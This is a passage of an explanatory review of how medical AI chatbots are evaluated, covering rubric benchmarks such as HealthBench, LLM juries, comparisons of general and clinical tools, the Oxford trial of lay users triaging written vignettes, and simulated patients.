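| Tells her to get emergency care now | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Says that a clot in the lung could cause these symptoms | +7 | +7 | +7 |
| Asks about swelling or pain in her legs | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Answers the question about ibuprofen and codeine | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Says that the pain is probably a pulled muscle | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 17 |

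The score is the total divided by the most points a reply could earn:

score = points earned ÷ sum of the positive points

The positive points add up to 27, so Reply A scores 19 ÷ 27, or 70%, and Reply B scores 17 ÷ 27, or 63%. A third reply that answered the ibuprofen question in plain language but blamed a pulled muscle would get 3 + 2 − 9 = −4 points, or −15%. The rubric clearly separates the worst reply from the others. But A and B are only seven percentage points apart, although A would send her to hospital and B might leave her at home with a clot. A heavier weight on emergency care would widen the gap, so the result depends on how well the physicians chose the points.

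Rubrics also favour long replies, because each extra statement is another chance to meet a criterion. In an earlier version of their *MedHELM* paper, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench rewards exhaustive, risk-averse answers. They think this makes it a good stress test for a chatbot that works alone, but not for an assistant that a doctor questions repeatedly. A patient with chest pain may also be better off with two sentences than with two pages that meet every criterion.

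HealthBench sorts its criteria into five groups, and models do better on some than on others. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% overall, according to *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench (All Set)* (2026), a page on Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results. The model scored 63.4% for accuracy, 63.3% for awareness of context, 55.6% for communication, 53.1% for completeness and 47.5% for following instructions. These scores are far below the 95% or so that leading models get on MedQA, so HealthBench can still distinguish between leading models.

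Average scores roughly doubled in the year before HealthBench came out, but *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance was a third lower. To measure worst-case performance, evaluators have the model answer the same message several times and count only the worst answer. This matters to patients, who usually get one answer and can't tell whether it is one of the model's better ones. The same survey describes models as unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information, both of which the woman with the clot needs them to do.

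In 2026 OpenAI followed this with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* (2026) lists the company's results. ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's own product for medical staff, scored 59.0%, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.4, 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Answers written by physicians ranked below all four. By late May, a system called MDIA had scored 62.7%. These results need independent confirmation because OpenAI wrote the test and its own product beat its competitors' models.

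### Models as graders

Physicians would need months to mark thousands of replies against rubrics by hand, so HealthBench uses an LLM to mark them. The LLM is given the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and judges whether the reply meets that criterion. Software then adds up the points. MedHELM's LLM jurors have a harder task, because they must judge how accurate or complete a text is.

Bedi, Cui and colleagues compared their jury's ratings with those of practising clinicians, who rated 56 of the same texts. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their ratings are unrelated. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the clinicians' average agreement with one another (0.43). The team concluded that a jury can stand in for clinicians.

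The data don't fully support that conclusion. In the 2025 version, the confidence interval for the jury's agreement runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury's agreement was 0.31 on clinical notes, below the 0.45 for a simple measure of word overlap, and 0.63 on patients' questions, below the 0.67 for an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The low agreement among clinicians is also a problem, because a model's score depends partly on which clinicians grade it.

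LLM graders may also favour answers from models related to them. Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer at the company that owns the medical reference UpToDate, said that LLMs "tend to reward family resemblance" when they score HealthBench. He has a commercial interest, but there is evidence for the effect. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians, and then three LLMs, compare the same pairs of anonymous AI answers to medical questions. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy.

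The LLMs usually agreed with the physicians about which of four systems was best, but not about the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5 across five aspects of quality. Combining the three into a jury gave −0.07, which is no better than ranking the systems at random. With only four systems, though, a single swap changes tau a lot. The LLMs also graded without a rubric, so the result is stronger evidence against juries like MedHELM's than against checklists like HealthBench's.

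### Two comparisons of general and specialised tools

Many doctors use AI tools made for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which search guidelines and journal articles and base their answers on what they find. In June 2026, two teams compared such tools with general-purpose models and got opposite results.

Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published the first study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives their affiliations as NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, and the University of Texas at Austin. They used 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve US physicians graded the answers to the doctors' questions from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity,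 without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings across six systems. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
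| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The sixth system, Google's AI Overview, answered only the doctors' questions and averaged 3.27, about the same as the two specialised tools. The physicians found no significant difference in safety. UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, which may explain part of its low score.

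The NYU team's HealthBench scores are much higher than those on other lists. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0 in the team's study but 55.6 in the compilation where GPT-5.4 scored 58.6. The team used a panel of three AI graders and a sample of the items, so the scoring probably differed, and HealthBench scores are comparable only within one study.

This study is evidence in favour of exams. The physicians' marks put the five systems in the same order as MedQA did, out of 120 possible orders. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close for their order to mean much, but both measures put all three general models above both specialised tools. The exam was less informative about the size of the differences. Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500 on MedQA, but by 0.28 points on the physicians' four-point scale, more than half the distance between the best and worst systems.

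OpenEvidence criticized the study, arguing that the general models had seen the MedQA and HealthBench answers in training while its own product had not. That objection doesn't apply to the 100 doctors' questions, which were never public. The team had added them because peer reviewers raised the same concern, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing in-house tool and had published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results.

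Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the paper came out. This became the study by Feng and colleagues, who work at the University of California, San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions. None of them is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participating physicians. Feng did the statistical analysis without knowing which system was which.

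The main set consisted of 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. An LLM lightly reworded them to remove identifying details. The company emailed 12,000 US physicians, and 149 completed the survey. Each saw questions from their own specialty with two anonymous answers side by side, and chose the better answer on accuracy, clinical utility, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. They could also call a tie. The main measure was

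win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

On accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +25 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 18 to 31. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both at about −2, and GPT-5.5 was at −21. OpenEvidence also led on the other four measures, with its largest margin, 39 points, on quality of sources. That margin is odd because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations. They may have responded to guidelines mentioned in the text or to an authoritative style.

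### Why the results conflict

Each study took its questions from doctors who already used the kind of tool that performed best in that study. The NYU doctors had chosen to ask GPT, and the other study's doctors had chosen OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, that those in the other study were far longer, and that "depending on how you use the models, you get different results."

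But the source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench. In the NYU study, AI graders scored OpenEvidence at least 14 points below every general model on HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence came out ahead, with a win difference of +14 on accuracy. The reversal must therefore have more to do with the graders, the scoring method or changes in the systems.

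NYU used twelve physicians, apparently without matching questions to their specialties, and they marked each answer separately. The second study used specialists who compared answers directly, which makes small differences easier to notice. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted finished the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among account holders and by 23 among the others. Familiarity with its style may therefore have helped it, but explains only part of its lead.

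Ratings also varied with answer length. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its win difference on accuracy was −23 when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter. Physicians took a median of about two minutes to compare two answers on five measures, which left little time to check facts, so their accuracy ratings may partly reflect how thorough an answer looked.

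The general models other than Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed between the studies, and OpenEvidence may have too. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little instruction on how to answer a clinician, and they attribute OpenEvidence's advantage to careful adaptation to its users. The 11-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians over GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional fits that explanation. Together, the two studies show that the choice of questions and graders can reverse a ranking even when physicians judge answers to real questions without knowing which system wrote them, but they don't establish that either kind of tool is better in general.

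A third group, a research network called ARISE that includes researchers at Stanford, measured harm instead of preference. It built a benchmark called NOHARM from more than 1,000 questions based on real requests for specialist advice, and its researchers rated how harmful each plausible response would be. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for four specialised tools and in 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of these errors were omissions of a critical recommendation. A hospital that cares most about avoiding dangerous omissions should give this result more weight than either preference ranking, although it too comes from written cases.

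### Rejections and edits in daily use

A hospital that has already installed an AI tool can collect evidence without hiring graders. Its software can record how often clinicians reject an answer or how much of a draft they change before signing it. KnowBench, a benchmark from a vendor, belongs to this family of measures. A simple version of the second measure is

edit share = words changed ÷ words in the draft

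These measures have advantages over a panel of experts. The person judging the text knows the patient and has a reason to get it right. Because they judge drafts as part of their normal work, the sample can grow to many thousands. The questions also stay current, unlike those in a fixed benchmark.

The edit share has the same weakness as exam accuracy, because it gives every word equal weight. Suppose a model drafts a 200-word discharge letter. One surgeon rewrites 60 words to suit her style, for an edit share of 30%. Another changes "left knee" to "right knee", for an edit share of 0.5%, and prevents a serious mistake. A third signs the letter unread and records the best possible score, 0%, whatever the letter's quality. A falling edit share could mean that the drafts are improving or that doctors have stopped checking them. To tell which, someone has to plant known errors in some drafts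 or have a second clinician review a sample of the signed letters.

Counting rejected suggestions can make a model look worse than it is. In an experiment within the ARISE study, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 did better on the safety benchmark, but Palmer reports that they gained less than they could have because they often ignored good advice. In a log, each of those cases would have counted against the model. Vendors have a commercial interest in the figures and usually control the log, so an outside check matters more here than for a public benchmark.

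Live measures record what a clinician does with a text, but not what happens to the patient afterwards. MedHELM, HealthBench and the two comparisons of June 2026 stop earlier, once an expert or a model has graded what the AI wrote. That grade may not match how the AI performs in practice, and expert ratings have sometimes differed from what researchers found on site. HealthBench also ends after one reply, so if the reply includes a question about the woman's legs, the test doesn't include her answer. Simulated conversations are meant to remove this limitation.

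## Members of the public using a chatbot to judge their symptoms

The third premise in the argument for medical chatbots is that people can get competent answers from a model and act on them. Testing this means giving a chatbot to people without medical training and scoring their decisions, as Bean and colleagues did in their Oxford trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

### The Oxford trial

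The team recruited its 1,298 participants in the late summer and autumn of 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It randomly assigned them to four groups, balanced so that each resembled the UK's adult population. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model, without knowing which. The models were GPT-4o, which members of the public were most likely to use; Llama 3, which anyone can download and adapt for a medical product; and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any source they liked, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the site of the NHS, the country's health service.

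Each participant judged up to two of ten vignettes, which are short written cases used in place of real patients. The conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a brain haemorrhage and a blood clot in the lung, which was also the diagnosis in the invented exam question. Each vignette addressed the reader as "you" and described the symptoms, then added details about lifestyle and medical history. Some of these details were deliberately irrelevant, so participants had to work out which ones mattered.

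Participants then answered two questions. For the first, they chose the healthcare service they thought they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The level of care a person decides to seek is called the disposition. For the second, they named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Data collection continued until each group had given 600 answers.

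Seven doctors produced the answer key. Three of them wrote the cases, starting from British clinical guidance, and revised each one until all three agreed on the best disposition. The other four read the finished cases without seeing the intended answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, including serious "red flag" conditions. The team merged the four lists and counted an answer to the second question as correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list.

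### Results with and without a chatbot

The team also gave the full vignettes directly to the models and collected 600 answers from each model. The table compares these answers with the results when people used the same models.

| Model | Right disposition, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
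| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. Participants who used them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

The comparison with the control group matters more than the drop that press coverage concentrated on, because a patient can't use the model without somebody describing the symptoms to it. That comparison showed no significant difference on disposition. Participants overall were right 43.0% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would achieve, and every group tended to choose too low a level of care.

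The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If about a third of the chatbot users' answers were correct, that odds ratio implies that roughly 47% of the control group's were. The control group was also more likely to name a red-flag condition.

In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment." That is fair for naming the illness but too strong for deciding where to go for care, which matters more to a patient. With 600 answers in each group, chance could produce a difference of five or six percentage points in that decision. The trial therefore can't rule out a small benefit or a small harm from chatbots, but it makes a large benefit from these three models very unlikely.

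Participants were mostly unaware of this. After the experiment, those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. They were about as confident in their answers as the control group.

### Matched exam questions

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam scores could have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions on the study's answer key, from 6 for the tinnitus case to 40 each for pneumonia and anaemia. Each model answered the questions for each case, which gave 30 pairs of exam and user scores.

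The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. Their exam score was higher than their users' score in all 30 pairs for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for disposition. In several pairs, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching case.

The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because guessing raises a multiple-choice score but hardly helps when a person has to name an illness unprompted. The correlation between a model's exam score on a topic and its users' success with a case on that topic is more informative. There was hardly any, so a company could not have used MedQA to decide which complaints its chatbot was ready to handle.

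The comparison between MedQA scores and human results has two weaknesses. There were only six tinnitus questions, so one wrong answer changes the tinnitus score by 17 percentage points, and noise that large can hide a correlation. It also compares topics, whereas most people use MedQA to compare models. Three models are too few to show whether a model with a higher overall score helps people more. The team also tried simulated users, but they predicted the human results poorly.

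### How the advice got lost

In the press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) describe a "two-way communication breakdown" between participants and the model. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and they had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones in its reply.

To study the first half, the team read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones case told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said in Science News' *Real-world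 medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to give out information slowly instead of all at once; doctors expect this and ask questions.

The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, the first reply was right, but the model added wrong suggestions when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One conversation included both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

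Two participants given the brain haemorrhage case received opposite advice from GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, prints both exchanges. One participant described a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt their eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended fluids, painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o mentioned meningitis and a brain haemorrhage and told this person to go to the emergency room.

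"Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the newspaper. Only the second participant mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of haemorrhage. But a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough that the model should have asked the first participant how the headache started, instead of giving advice that could have led to a patient's death.

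Even with partial information, the models mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. Command R+ did so most often, although its lead is within the margin of error and it was the weakest of the three at naming conditions when tested without participants. Many participants therefore had a correct suggestion on their screen and left it out of their answer.

Participants probably missed the correct condition because the models also suggested wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants' final answers contained 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at choosing which to keep. Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author, writes in Gavi's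 *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they answered.

Some participants' habits made things worse. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be causing the symptoms, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. Two explained their choices as if they had consulted a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others used the chatbot well. One participant with the kidney-stone case corrected Llama 3 after it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have held back some symptoms to check the model's suggestions against them, which is a sensible test but gives the model less information to work with.

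### How much the design explains

Each participant was paid £2.25, and some may have rushed, typing one line and accepting the first reply. Low effort would have reduced scores in all four groups, though, and the control group named more conditions for the same pay. It could still explain part of the gap if extra effort improves results more with a chatbot than with a search engine. A motivated user might write a fuller first message and ask better follow-up questions, but we can't tell from the trial how much that would have helped. Dropouts are a less likely explanation, because the 101 people who left after the opening survey were spread fairly evenly across the groups.

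The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between the models alone and the people using them. A list passed if it included one correct condition, so longer lists were more likely to pass. Participants named only one or two conditions, while an LLM asked for every relevant condition can easily produce half a dozen. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is fairer because people in both groups answered the same question in a text box.

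The software that matched answers to the key accepted differences of up to 20% of the characters. This allows for misspellings, but seems likely to reject "clot in the lung" for "pulmonary embolism". The team tested the software on 200 hand-scored answers. It missed 2 of the 48 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones, so matching errors can't explain much of the result.

The disposition scores raise a bigger problem, because the models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases. Participants who passed on every detail and followed the reply would still have been wrong almost half the time. Participants were right in 43.0% of cases, so perfect communication would have gained them about 13 percentage points. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and its users was too small to distinguish from chance. The disposition results are therefore partly evidence against the second premise,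 that competence holds on real clinical tasks, and poor communication explains only some of the failure. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, told the newspaper that models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports and get far less experience of the free-form decisions doctors learn to make in practice.

The answer key may also have been too strict. The three doctors who agreed on the dispositions had also written the cases, and the four independent doctors supplied diagnoses but not dispositions. Choosing the emergency department when the correct answer was "ambulance" counted as an error, just as staying at home did. A more lenient key would raise everyone's score, but it would favour the chatbot users only if their errors were milder than the control group's. There was little sign of that in the trial, since the groups' choices did not differ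 significantly in urgency either.

In the same newspaper report, Ethan Goh, who leads the ARISE network, raised the more basic objection that people may talk differently about made-up scenarios than about their own health. Someone with real gallstones can say exactly where it hurts when a chatbot asks, while a participant can only report what the vignette contains. A real patient also has a stronger reason to keep asking. However, the vignettes also helped participants, because doctors had already selected the symptoms and described them clearly. Real patients may also be frightened or in pain. Nobody knows whether using vignettes made the task easier or harder overall.

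Bean and colleagues used vignettes to avoid putting participants at risk, and suggest moving on to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with written cases. That order is sensible for safety, but it means their trial measures how people reason about an illness they don't have.

### A symptom checker that improved decisions

*Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making*, by Kopka, Wang and colleagues, reports an earlier trial in Germany that compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom checker. Symptom checkers are apps built to suggest possible causes and a level of care, and researchers had been testing them for years before LLMs became popular. The trial's 27 vignettes were closer to real patients' own words because they came from people who had written down their symptoms while deciding whether to seek care.

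In March 2024, 600 participants each read one vignette and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either Ada or ChatGPT and chose again, earning a small bonus if their final decision was right. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

Almost all of the clear difference came from cases that people could have treated at home. Before getting advice, participants recognised few of these, because most wanted to see a doctor. Ada raised the share they got right from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. Both tools seemed to help with emergencies, where accuracy rose from 63.6% to 81.8% with Ada and from 68.2% to 90.9% with ChatGPT. But only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, too few to rule out chance.

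These results make it harder to attribute the Oxford findings entirely to what participants typed. In the German trial, the researchers entered the full vignette themselves and showed participants the output, so participants couldn't leave out any symptoms. ChatGPT's advice still didn't improve decisions overall. Because the researchers did the typing, the trial can't show how Ada or ChatGPT would do with users who enter their own symptoms.

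Most participants kept their first decision, 73% after seeing Ada's advice and 83% after seeing ChatGPT's. Of the 50 who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's reply, 39 moved to a more urgent level of care. More urgent care helps someone with a haemorrhage but wastes a doctor's time if the person has a cold, so a tool's average effect depends on the mix of cases. The Oxford participants tended to choose too little care, and a cautious chatbot could in principle have helped them. The German participants had many mild cases and already leaned towards seeing a doctor, so they did not need more caution.

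Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people while they used one of the two tools. People who felt sure about the symptoms saw little reason to look for advice. Others compared the advice with their own experience and accepted it if it fitted. When a reply listed many possible illnesses or contradicted what they had believed, some stopped weighing the advice and decided to see a doctor quickly. One participant had been fairly sure that the case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first.

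Some interviewees liked that Ada gave figures with its suggestions, such as how many people in a hundred with these symptoms have a given condition. ChatGPT gave none. Participants in the Oxford trial also had several suggestions and little idea which to believe, so showing how likely each one is might help. Neither trial tested that change on its own. Ada was chosen because it had been among the best symptom checkers in earlier studies, and a weaker app might have done no better than ChatGPT.

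### Whether the result holds for newer models

In response to the Oxford trial, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out GPT-4o, that its successors were significantly better at health questions, and that they were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that users would benefit. All three models in the trial already named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases when working alone, so better medical knowledge could do little to help users identify relevant conditions.

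An incomplete first message may matter less if the model asks better questions, such as where the stomach pain is or how the headache began. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with people who had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app discussed their symptoms with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used standard questions from medical training, and two used questions the model chose.

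The team judged accuracy using participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. For 517 of these cases, clinicians checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-guided one, and each was individually more accurate than it, because the model led the interview and kept it going. The versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those with the model's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

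The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians couldn't ask questions or examine anyone, so we can infer little from this about how they would do in a surgery. But the result does suggest that ordinary people, when questioned properly, can give a model the information it needs. This is good evidence that better chatbot design can fix part of the Oxford failure.

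The study doesn't settle the third premise. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not what participants decided after reading them, and a user who receives five possible diagnoses still has to choose what to do. The study also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether using the chatbot left anyone better off. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had received a diagnosis and reported it, although the team found that these participants differed little from the others in age, sex and type of illness.

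In response to the complaint about old models, Payne says that studies of newer ones for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, suggest that the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, a study of models working alone, partly supports her. It tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, each repeated ten times. The best model, o1-mini, gave correct advice 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall than older ones. The newest models it names, such as o4-mini, date from 2025, so this too is weak evidence about the models people use now. The study also did not test whether people follow the advice.

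People with some medical training may find it easier to get help from an LLM. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Rheumatology cases differ from everyday complaints, but medical students can also recognise a plausible suggestion, which the Oxford participants found difficult.

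A much larger trial with lay users has finished in China. Its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of 1 July 2025. According to a copy of the record published by Syfrah (2025), a website that tracks clinical trials, each participant read one of 48 vignettes, made a first judgment without help and then revised it using either DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. The main measures are whether participants include the right diagnosis in their top three and whether they choose the right level of care from four options. The researchers also gave the vignettes to 33 experienced physicians and to several models working alone.

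This design could address some of the objections to the Oxford trial. It has almost five times as many vignettes, spread equally over the four levels of care, and it records what people thought before they used the tool. But the team registered the trial only in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, so the registration can't prove that they chose the outcomes before seeing the data. The team also used different cutoffs to exclude hasty participants, removing people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. This difference may remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better than it is.

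The results of the Chinese trial do not appear to have been published. No other published trial seems to have compared the decisions of members of the public using a 2026 model with those of people who had no chatbot. The Oxford result therefore still stands for the models of 2024, but whether it applies to current ones is an open question. Mahdi plans further studies over time and in other languages. If the trial were repeated, the control group would be different and possibly stronger, because AI summaries in search results were still in limited use when the Oxford participants looked up their symptoms.

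## Testing in conversation without real patients

The Oxford team needed almost eight weeks to collect its data, which is a long time for a company that wants to test every new model. Two substitutes offer some of the realism of a conversation without recruiting anyone. One is scripted patient messages, which researchers write in advance so that every model receives the same words. The other is a simulated user, an LLM that plays the patient and writes its messages during the conversation.

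### How a simulated user works

Researchers would have one LLM play the woman with the clot in her lung. They would give it her whole case, including the operation, the contraceptive pill and the swollen calf, and tell it to write as a layperson and not to invent symptoms. The chatbot being tested would not be given the case. The patient model would write an opening message, and software would pass messages between it and the chatbot. If the chatbot asked about her legs, the patient model could mention the swollen calf. Researchers would then score the chatbot's diagnosis or the patient model's decision.

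An early medical example is CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The model being tested had to interview a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis.

Newer simulators have more detailed instructions. The one in *ResidencyRL* (2026), which runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, matches each patient's vocabulary to their background. A patient who knows little about medicine might mention "the little white heart pill" instead of giving the drug's name and dose. Some of the simulated patients are cooperative and articulate, and others are evasive.

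### Simulated users in the Oxford study

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated users, all played by GPT-4o, in place of people. They told GPT-4o that it had no medical knowledge and should use lay language and keep its messages short. It discussed each of the ten cases ten times with each of the three chatbots, 300 conversations in total, and then answered the same two questions as the human participants.

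The simulated users chose the right disposition in 57.3% of conversations, compared with less than 44.2% for real participants using the same chatbots. For naming a relevant condition, the figures were 60.7% and less than 34.5%.

The simulation reproduced part of the problem. The chatbots named a relevant condition far more often when they read the full case themselves (94.9%), so some information was lost even between two models. But on disposition, the simulated users did as well as the chatbots alone. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, so one possible reason is that it had the full case and could choose the right disposition by itself in 64.7% of cases.

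The simulated users also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, they chose the right disposition either in all ten conversations or in none. Real people given the same case and chatbot varied much more. Two of them described the same brain haemorrhage in slightly different words and received opposite advice, a kind of failure that ten near-identical conversations are unlikely to reveal.

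A simulation that made every chatbot look too good could still be useful if it showed which cases would cause trouble. To check this, the team fitted a straight line for each chatbot across the ten cases:

human score = a + b × simulated score

The slope, *b*, is how many points the expected human score rises for each one-point rise in the simulated score. With a slope of 0.33, people should score 33 points higher on a case that simulated users always get right than on one that simulated users always get wrong. With a slope of zero, the expected human score is the same for both cases, so the simulation doesn't help a developer predict it.

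| Chatbot | Slope for disposition | Slope for naming a condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For naming conditions, the simulation had no detectable predictive value. The disposition slopes slightly understate how well the simulator predicted people's results, because most of the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. A slope near 1 would have required people to fail almost completely on some cases and succeed almost completely on others, so even a simulator that sorted the cases well would have had a lower slope. The margins of error are wide because each line was fitted to only ten cases, and a moderate relationship remains possible for some of the chatbots. The study is good evidence against trusting this simulator, which used a short prompt and a 2024 model, but weaker evidence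 against simulation in general.

### Making simulated users more like people

Studies from 2026 suggest that better models alone won't make simulated users behave like real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 non-medical tasks with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favourably than real people did.

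*The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with people who had filled in the same symptom questionnaires. Two people can have the same total score but different symptoms, for example if one can't sleep and the other has no appetite. The symptoms of patients simulated by 17 models varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real respondents with the same total. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. They were still less varied than real people when the simulations used larger models, reasoning or published character descriptions. Giving the simulator a real person's pattern of symptoms reduced the problem.

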